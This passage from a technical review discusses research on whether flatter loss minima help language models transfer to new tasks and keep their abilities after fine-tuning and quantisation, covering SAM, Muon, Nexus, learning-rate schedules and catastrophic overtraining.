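The evidence for flatness was slightly stronger among pairs of models with nearly equal loss. When two losses were within 0.01 of each other, the flatter model scored higher in 57% to 77% of pairs, depending on the group. The highest figure comes from 17 of 22 pairs. If the pairs were independent, a result that high would happen by chance less than 1% of the time, but they probably aren't, since one model can belong to several pairs.

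The link was stronger for following general instructions, an ability the models had not been trained for. O'Neill and colleagues measured this ability with the IFEval test, comparing AdamW with Muon, a newer training algorithm, on each of the four tasks. Across the eight models, the trace had a rank correlation of −0.71 with the IFEval score, compared with −0.36 for the loss. On all four tasks, the Muon model was flatter and followed instructions better than the AdamW model.

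With only eight models, a rank correlation has to reach about 0.74 to pass the usual 5% test, and that assumes the points are independent. These come in pairs, so they aren't fully independent. If the choice of algorithm made no difference, Muon would still do better in all four comparisons one time in 16. The Muon runs also used a learning rate about three times lower and reached a slightly lower loss. Muon might preserve general abilities for a reason unrelated to flatness.

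In a separate experiment, O'Neill and colleagues varied the number of passes through the training data. Sharper models tended to score higher on the trained task (correlation 0.34) and lower on IFEval (correlation −0.19 after allowing for loss). The difference in training length could have caused the differences in sharpness and in both scores. Still, a model that has specialised in one task may well be sharper, and if so, the flattest model would not be the best choice for every purpose.

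### Nearby minima as a rival explanation

Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Nexus*, propose that transfer depends on how close together the minima for different kinds of text lie. Pretraining data mix many sources, such as web pages, mathematics and computer code. The weights that minimise the average loss may lie near the best weights for each source, or they may be a compromise far from all of them. For a new task, the loss is approximately

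loss at the task's nearest minimum + ½ × distance² × curvature along the way.

Flatness reduces the curvature and closeness reduces the distance, so either could improve transfer.

To isolate closeness, Chen and colleagues analyse a simple case in which every source and every new task has a bowl-shaped loss with the same curvature a in all directions. If σ² is the average squared distance of the tasks' minima from their centre and there are K sources, then

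expected loss on a new task = training loss + aσ²/K.

Suppose a = 1 and there are ten sources. One solution has σ² = 1, and its bowls have a lowest loss of 1.05. Another has σ² = 0.2 and a lowest loss of 1.41. Both have an expected training loss of 1.50, but on a new task the first has an expected loss of 1.60 and the second 1.52. Both solutions have the same curvature, so no measure of flatness could distinguish them.

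With 50 sources, the penalty for spread-out minima would be a fifth as large. The calculation also assumes that new tasks resemble the training sources as much as those sources resemble each other, which is doubtful for mathematics or programming exams.

Finding the minimum for every source during training would take far too much computation. The Nexus method instead encourages the gradients from different batches of text to point the same way:

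1. Make a temporary copy of the model.
2. Update the copy on several batches in turn, scaling each gradient to a fixed length and computing it after the previous update.
3. Pass the copy's total movement to AdamW as if it were an ordinary gradient, and use it to update the original model.

The order matters because the second gradient depends on the first step. With two batches, step size γ and no rescaling, the two gradients add up, on average over both orders, to about

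g₁ + g₂ − (γ/2)∇(g₁·g₂).

Moving against this sum lowers both losses and raises g₁·g₂, which is large when a step that lowers the loss on one batch also lowers it on the other. Nexus needs no extra gradient computations and lengthened training by less than 3%.

Chen and colleagues tested models with up to 3 billion weights. The largest gave these results:

| | AdamW alone | With Nexus |
|---|---|---|
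| Pretraining loss | 1.606 | 1.602 |
| Loss on a separate body of text | 1.302 | 1.290 |
| Average accuracy on eight tests | 37.1% | 40.3% |
| GSM8K (school mathematics) | 44% | 59% |
| MATH (harder mathematics) | 32% | 40% |
| HumanEval (programming) | 43% | 47% |
| GPQA (advanced science) | 32.8% | 29.6% |

A second pair of runs gave a similar average gain, so the overall result is probably not due to chance. But the two mathematics tests account for about nine-tenths of that gain. The GSM8K advantage disappeared under a different schedule for lowering the learning rate, where AdamW alone scored 60% and AdamW with Nexus scored 59%. The effect on average loss across the eight tests was more consistent, with a drop of about 0.03 under both schedules.

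It is much less clear that closeness caused the improvement. Chen and colleagues measured closeness by training each finished model further on each test's material until it reached a nearby minimum, then recording how far the weights had moved. Nexus shortened these distances only slightly. If the curvature and the loss at the minimum stay the same, the part of the loss due to distance is proportional to the square of the distance. The last column below shows the most that closeness could explain, calculated as if all of the original loss came from distance.

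| Test | Reduction in distance | Reduction in loss | Most that closeness could explain |
|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | 2.7% | 0.032 | 0.067 |
| MATH | 0.2% | 0.028 | 0.005 |
| HumanEval | 0.6% | 0.030 | 0.014 |
| GPQA (hardest questions) | 0.4% | 0.029 | 0.015 |

Closeness could account for all of the improvement on GSM8K, but only about half or less of it on the other three tests. The rest of the improvement on those tests would have to come from lower curvature or from better minima nearby. Even the GSM8K result does not fully fit the proposed mechanism, because the gradients for that test became less similar to the pretraining gradients, not more.

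Nexus also made the models flatter. At step 50,000 of pretraining a 1-billion-weight model, the top eigenvalue was 1.6 with Nexus and 8.3 without it. The experiment is therefore another case where the flatter of two models with nearly equal loss transferred better, although Chen and colleagues designed it to test a different idea. They acknowledge that they cannot separate the effects of flatness and closeness.

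Two other comparisons by Chen and colleagues give less direct evidence about flatness. Halving AdamW's batch size improved performance on other tasks relative to pretraining loss, though by less than Nexus did late in training. Keskar and colleagues had linked small batches to flatter minima, so flatness could explain this improvement too. Muon gave no advantage over AdamW at the same pretraining loss, although it had produced the flatter models in the fine-tuning study. Chen and colleagues do not report how flat their Muon model was, so flatness may not have helped, or Muon may not have produced a flatter model this time.

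## Does a flatter pretrained model keep more of its abilities after fine-tuning and compression?

Flatter pretrained models usually keep more of their abilities when fine-tuning or compression changes their weights. The evidence for this is stronger than the evidence on transfer, partly because the benefit follows almost directly from what curvature measures, which is how quickly the loss rises as the weights change.

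### Distance and curvature

Fine-tuning moves a model's weights by some change Δ. So does quantisation, which rounds each weight to one of a few allowed values. By the earlier approximation, the pretraining loss then rises by about ½ΔᵀHΔ. If κ is the curvature in the direction of the move, this becomes

forgetting ≈ ½ × ‖Δ‖² × κ.

A move of length 2 raises the pretraining loss by 0.5 if the curvature along it is 0.25, but by only 0.1 if the curvature is 0.05. Halving the length of the move reduces the rise in loss as much as dividing the curvature by four.

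For quantisation, the relevant measure of curvature is closer to the trace of the Hessian, Tr(H). Four-bit quantisation rounds each weight to one of 16 values. If these values are evenly spaced with a gap g, the rounding errors are spread evenly between −g/2 and g/2, with variance g²/12. Treating the errors as independent noise gives an expected rise in loss of (g²/24) × Tr(H). Removing one bit roughly doubles the gap, which quadruples the predicted rise. Practical methods often do better than this estimate because they space the values unevenly or choose the rounding to preserve the layer's outputs.

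### When more pretraining makes a model worse

Longer pretraining can improve a model but leave it worse after fine-tuning. Springer, Goyal and colleagues (2025) call this catastrophic overtraining in *Overtrained Language Models Are Harder to Fine-Tune*. They took versions of OLMo-1B, an open language model with a billion weights, saved at different points in pretraining, and fine-tuned them to follow instructions. The version pretrained on 3 trillion tokens was better before fine-tuning than the one pretrained on 2.3 trillion. After fine-tuning, it scored about 3% lower on an instruction-following test and 2% lower on science questions, roughly level with a version pretrained on 1.5 trillion tokens. The effect did not appear in a model with 7 billion weights pretrained on up to 3 trillion tokens.

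These versions came from a single training run in which the learning rate was falling, so the later ones differed in learning rate as well as in the amount of text. To remove this difference, Springer and colleagues trained models with 15 to 90 million weights on 4 to 128 billion tokens, lowering the learning rate to zero in every run. Random noise of a fixed size did more damage to models that had trained for longer. With enough noise, this damage eventually exceeded the gains from extra pretraining.

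Fine-tuning at a fixed learning rate showed the same pattern. Choosing the best rate for each new task helped, but with enough pretraining, the loss on ordinary text still got worse for four of six tasks. Performance on the new task got worse for two of the six.

Springer and colleagues explain the effect with a two-layer linear network that learns a true rule one feature at a time, strongest first. Learning a feature of strength σ lowers the loss by σ². But noise can then disturb the part of the network that represents the feature, which raises the loss by 2dγ²σ, where d is the number of inputs and γ is the noise's standard deviation. With 100 inputs and γ = 0.05, this increase is 0.5σ. Learning a feature of strength 1 lowers the loss by 1 and raises it by 0.5, so the noisy network's loss falls overall. Learning a feature of strength 0.3 lowers the loss by only 0.09 and raises it by 0.15,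 so the noisy network's loss is higher than if it had not learned the feature.

This network gets sharper because it has learned more of the true rule, and it has memorised nothing. Growing fragility during pretraining is therefore not by itself a sign of memorisation.

### Pretraining with SAM

If curvature causes the forgetting, a training method that lowers curvature should reduce forgetting. Watts and colleagues tested this by pretraining models with 20, 60 and 150 million weights on up to 192 billion tokens, using either AdamW or SAM. They tuned the learning rates for AdamW and used the same ones for SAM, which favoured AdamW.

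They then fine-tuned the models on five data sets covering code, mathematics, instructions and music, at many learning rates. A model can avoid forgetting by learning little, so they compared forgetting between models that had reached the same loss on the new task.

SAM reduced forgetting most when models were fine-tuned on code. In models with 60 million weights pretrained on 192 billion tokens, fine-tuning raised the pretraining loss by about 0.5 with AdamW and 0.1 with SAM, an 80% reduction in forgetting. SAM helped least on general instructions, perhaps because that text was most like the pretraining data. SAM did better even though its models usually had a similar or slightly higher pretraining loss before fine-tuning.

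SAM's advantage grew with the amount of pretraining, as AdamW models became more fragile. Both methods used the same number of tokens, so SAM used about twice the computation. Training AdamW for longer to match that computation would probably not have closed the gap, since AdamW models forgot more when pretrained on more tokens.

SAM might also have helped only because its models learned more slowly and so were at an earlier, less fragile stage of training. To test this, Watts and colleagues compared models with the same pretraining loss, and the SAM models still forgot less. On code, music and one mathematics data set, AdamW models began to do worse after fine-tuning once their pretraining loss fell to about 3.43, while SAM models kept improving over the same range.

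SAM also helped when fine-tuning used elastic weight consolidation, which penalises changes to weights with high Fisher information. The two methods therefore seem to protect old abilities in partly different ways.

### A billion weights

Using SAM throughout pretraining takes a lot of extra compute, so Watts and colleagues also tried it only at the end, while the learning rate was falling. In a 60-million-weight model, using SAM for just the last 10% of training kept much of the benefit. They then took OLMo-2-1B, already trained on 4 trillion tokens, and trained it on 50 billion more with either AdamW or SAM.

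Watts and colleagues measured forgetting as the drop in average score on ten standard tests. Among models with the same fine-tuning loss, SAM reduced forgetting by 31% after training on MetaMath, a set of mathematics problems, by 22% on a second mathematics set and by 35% on general instructions. The results on music are unclear, because they report an improvement on all four data sets in one place but no improvement on music in their conclusion.

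Four-bit quantisation lowered the average score by 40% less in the SAM model, measuring both drops from the AdamW model's original score. Most of that difference came from one test, the GSM8K school mathematics problems:

| | AdamW before | AdamW after | SAM before | SAM after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All ten tests | 43.2 | 38.9 | 42.9 | 40.6 |
| GSM8K | 44.0 | 21.6 | 42.5 | 35.2 |
| Average of the other nine | 43.1 | 40.8 | 43.0 | 41.2 |

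Without GSM8K, the reduction would be about 17%, so the benefit is concentrated in arithmetic and the average makes it look broader than it is. The benefit is still useful, because arithmetic is easily damaged in other ways too.

The smaller models give broader evidence because Watts and colleagues measured their loss on ordinary text. For a 60-million-weight model trained on 24 billion tokens, four-bit quantisation raised the loss by 0.14 when the model had been trained with AdamW and by 0.08 when it had been trained with SAM. At the largest token counts, the rise was two to three times smaller with SAM. Adding random noise to the weights gave similar results. Watts and colleagues scaled the noise to the size of each layer's weights, so SAM's advantage could not have come from making one layer larger and the next one smaller.

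### Does the measured curvature explain the gain?

SAM might protect old abilities for reasons unrelated to flatness. To check, Watts and colleagues took the 60-million-weight models fine-tuned on code and measured the curvature along the path that fine-tuning took. Curvature rose with the amount of pretraining, but it rose more slowly with SAM than with AdamW and was always lower. Higher peak learning rates also lowered it.

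Low curvature explains the direction of the gain in these models, but the formula predicts its size less accurately. It usually predicted more forgetting than Watts and colleagues observed, which means the loss rose more slowly than a quadratic curve as the weights moved away from their pretrained values. The prediction was close for models with little pretraining and for small fine-tuning learning rates. It was worst for AdamW models with the most pretraining, where SAM also helped most.

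The path also depends on the model, since two models fine-tuned on the same data move in different directions. The measured curvature therefore describes a particular combination of model and fine-tuning run. *A Scalable Measure of Loss Landscape Curvature for Analyzing the Training Dynamics* (2026) introduces a measure of this kind that takes less compute. It estimates the curvature of one loss along the path that training on another loss would take. The paper uses it to choose how much pretraining text to mix into fine-tuning data, to balance learning the new task against keeping old abilities.

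### The edge of stability

The learning rate η can control curvature without SAM because gradient descent can settle only where the top eigenvalue of the Hessian is at most 2/η, as in the earlier learning-rate experiments. At a distance x from the bottom of a valley with curvature h, the gradient is hx, so one step moves the weights to (1 − ηh)x. With η = 0.1 and h = 15, each step multiplies x by −0.5, so the weights overshoot but still approach the bottom. With h = 25, each step multiplies x by −1.5, so the weights move further away.

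In 2021, Jeremy Cohen and colleagues reported that the top eigenvalue tends to rise during gradient descent until it reaches this limit, and then hovers around it. They named this the edge of stability. Lowering the learning rate from 0.1 to 0.01 raises the limit from 20 to 200, so the network can become much sharper.

This rule may not hold exactly for language models. Rofin, Varre and Flammarion (2026), in *(How) Learning Rates Regulate Catastrophic Overtraining*, note that nobody has proved it for them, because they train on random batches, usually see each text once, and use methods such as AdamW that rescale each weight's step. But they did find that sharpness rose when the learning rate fell in two open models, SmolLM3 and Apertus. They estimated sharpness by adding random noise to a model's weights and measuring how much its predictions changed. Sharpness stayed level while the learning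 rate was constant and jumped when the rate began to fall. In SmolLM3, forgetting after fine-tuning jumped at the same point.

This suggests why the settings that give the best pretraining loss can be poor preparation for fine-tuning. Lowering the learning rate lets the weights settle closer to the bottom of the valley, which lowers the loss, but it also lets them settle in a narrower one. Watts and colleagues found this trade-off in 60-million-weight models trained on 192 billion tokens:

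- **Peak learning rate.** The best pretraining loss came at a moderate rate. Higher rates gave less forgetting for the same learning on code, and quantisation did the least damage at the highest rate they tried, ten times the one that was best for pretraining.
- **Length of the decay.** Lowering the learning rate over the last 20% of training gave the best pretraining loss. Lowering it over only the last 5%, the shortest period they tried, gave the best results after fine-tuning.

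### Too many tokens, or too low a learning rate?

The amount of training text may matter less than Springer and colleagues supposed if the falling learning rate makes models fragile. Catalan-Tatjer, Ajroldi and Geiping (2025) argue this for quantisation in *Training Dynamics Impact Post-Training Quantization Robustness*, using saved versions of open models with up to 32 billion weights. In SmolLM3, the damage from four-bit quantisation stayed roughly level for about 10 trillion tokens of training and then rose sharply as the learning rate fell.

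Open models often switch to different data when the learning rate is lowered, so Catalan-Tatjer and colleagues also trained their own models, each with 160 million weights. They lowered the learning rate after 12, 28, 46, 64, 82 or 100 billion tokens, and quantisation did similar damage in every case. The trace of the Hessian, much like the damage, stayed level while the learning rate was constant and rose abruptly as the learning rate fell.

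This seems to conflict with the controlled experiments by Springer and colleagues, where the learning rate always fell to zero and longer training still made models more fragile. The schedule's shape may explain part of the difference. Springer and colleagues lowered the rate throughout training, along a cosine curve. When Catalan-Tatjer and colleagues did the same, damage also grew with the number of training tokens. When they held the rate constant and lowered it only at the end, damage grew more slowly in a 70-million-weight model and not at all in the larger one.

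The amount of training relative to model size could also matter. The 160-million-weight model was trained on at most about 625 tokens per weight, while the 60-million-weight model in the SAM experiments was trained on 3,200. The smaller model became more fragile under quantisation at high token counts even when its learning rate fell only at the end.

Results from Catalan-Tatjer and colleagues also help show whether distance or curvature matters more. Models trained at lower learning rates moved a shorter distance when quantised, yet their loss rose more, so their greater curvature must have outweighed the shorter distance. In another comparison, models trained at peak learning rates of 0.001 and 0.003 reached a similar loss, but quantisation harmed the 0.003 model less.

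Averaging a model's weights over several points in training can lower the loss without lowering the learning rate. At full precision, averaging did worse than lowering the rate, but with three-bit weights it did as well or better. It also led to flatter minima. SAM, higher learning rates and weight averaging work in different ways, yet all three reduced both curvature and damage. This makes it less likely that the link between curvature and damage is a side effect of one method.

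### Small steps in fine-tuning

A high learning rate reduces forgetting when used in pretraining but increases it when used in fine-tuning. Rofin and colleagues fine-tuned four models with about a billion weights each. Among models that reached the same loss on the fine-tuning data, those fine-tuned at lower rates kept more of their general abilities, and their internal features rotated less during fine-tuning.

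They explain this by noting that doubling the step roughly doubles the change in the features but less than doubles the reduction in loss, because the loss curves upwards. If the slope and curvature are both 1 at the start of each step, a step of 0.5 lowers the loss by 0.375 and a step of 1 lowers it by 0.5. Lowering the loss by 1.5 then takes four steps of 0.5, with a total movement of 2, or three steps of 1, with a total movement of 3.

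Greater curvature makes large steps even less efficient. Sharp models may therefore move further to learn the same thing, and they also lose more of their existing abilities for each unit of distance. Rofin and colleagues found that later, sharper versions of OLMo-1B changed their features more for a given reduction in loss. They acknowledge that their evidence linking the falling learning rate, sharpness and forgetting in large models is mainly correlational.

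### Small noise and large noise

The Hessian describes only small changes to the weights, so a model that is flat near its minimum may not tolerate large ones. Jacobson, Feinberg and colleagues (2026), in *Incorruptible Neural Networks*, tested this with image classifiers intended for analogue chips, whose components store weights imprecisely. They compared ordinary training with SAM and with a method that adds random noise to the weights at each training step. The table shows accuracy on CIFAR-100, a set of photographs in 100 classes, using the best setting of each method for each noise level. Noise levels are relative to the largest weights in each part of the network.

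| Noise when tested | Ordinary training | SAM | Training with noise |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 79.3% | 81.2% | 79.0% |
| 0.02 | 77.2% | 79.1% | 77.7% |
| 0.03 | 72.0% | 76.8% | 76.3% |
| 0.05 | 56.2% | 66.5% | 71.0% |
| 0.07 | 47.1% | 53.6% | 61.4% |

SAM was best against small noise, but training with noise was clearly better against large noise. Increasing SAM's radius did not solve this, because at a large radius SAM quickly moved into a region so flat that the gradients almost vanished, and training stalled before the loss was low. Starting with a radius of zero and increasing it gradually raised SAM's accuracy at the highest noise level from 53.6% to 60.2%, but the same change raised the accuracy of training with noise to 65.3%.

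Jacobson and colleagues also found that the best training noise was usually larger than the test noise. They did not study language models, but the same issue could arise there with three-bit quantisation or long fine-tuning, which may move the weights too far for curvature at the minimum to be a good guide.

### Keeping old abilities and learning new ones

A model can forget less simply because it learns less from fine-tuning. The experiments with SAM avoid this problem by comparing models that learned the new task equally well, but as a result they show little about which model could learn more. In an earlier workshop paper, Watts and colleagues report that the SAM models could also reach a lower loss on the new task than the AdamW models.

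Further evidence comes from larger models. In *Pre-training LLM without Learning Rate Decay Enhances Supervised Fine-Tuning*, Yano, Kiyono and colleagues (2026) pretrained models with 1 billion and 8 billion weights, either keeping the learning rate constant after a brief warm-up or lowering it in one of several ways. They then fine-tuned every model to follow instructions, choosing the best learning rate for each. The table compares the constant rate with the best of the other schedules on each measure.

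| Model size | Difference in pretraining loss | Difference in score after fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|
| 1 billion | 0.071 higher | 0.3 points higher |
| 8 billion | 0.127 higher | 1.1 points higher |

The constant rate remained ahead, by 0.7 points, when Yano and colleagues trained the smaller model on 2 trillion tokens. These differences are small, and the score mixes new abilities with old ones because it averages tests of instruction following, truthfulness and general knowledge.

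Lowering the learning rate made the trace two to three times larger, and among the 1-billion-weight models the trace had a correlation of −0.71 with the score after fine-tuning. With only seven schedules, that falls short of the correlation of about 0.75 in size needed to pass the usual 5% test. The better scores may also have a cause other than flatness. A model whose learning rate never fell has not fully settled, so fine-tuning it at a lower rate might give it some easy improvements that the other models had already made.

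These results also don't show that flatter models contain different circuits. Rofin and colleagues compared internal features before and after fine-tuning, but we can't tell from a rotation of those features whether they belong to a shared circuit or to a store of separate answers. Two models can have the same circuit and still differ in how well they tolerate noise, like the two versions of the earlier one-unit ReLU network. Scaling the noise to each layer, as in the SAM experiments, removes that difference, but not differences in scale between neurons within a layer.
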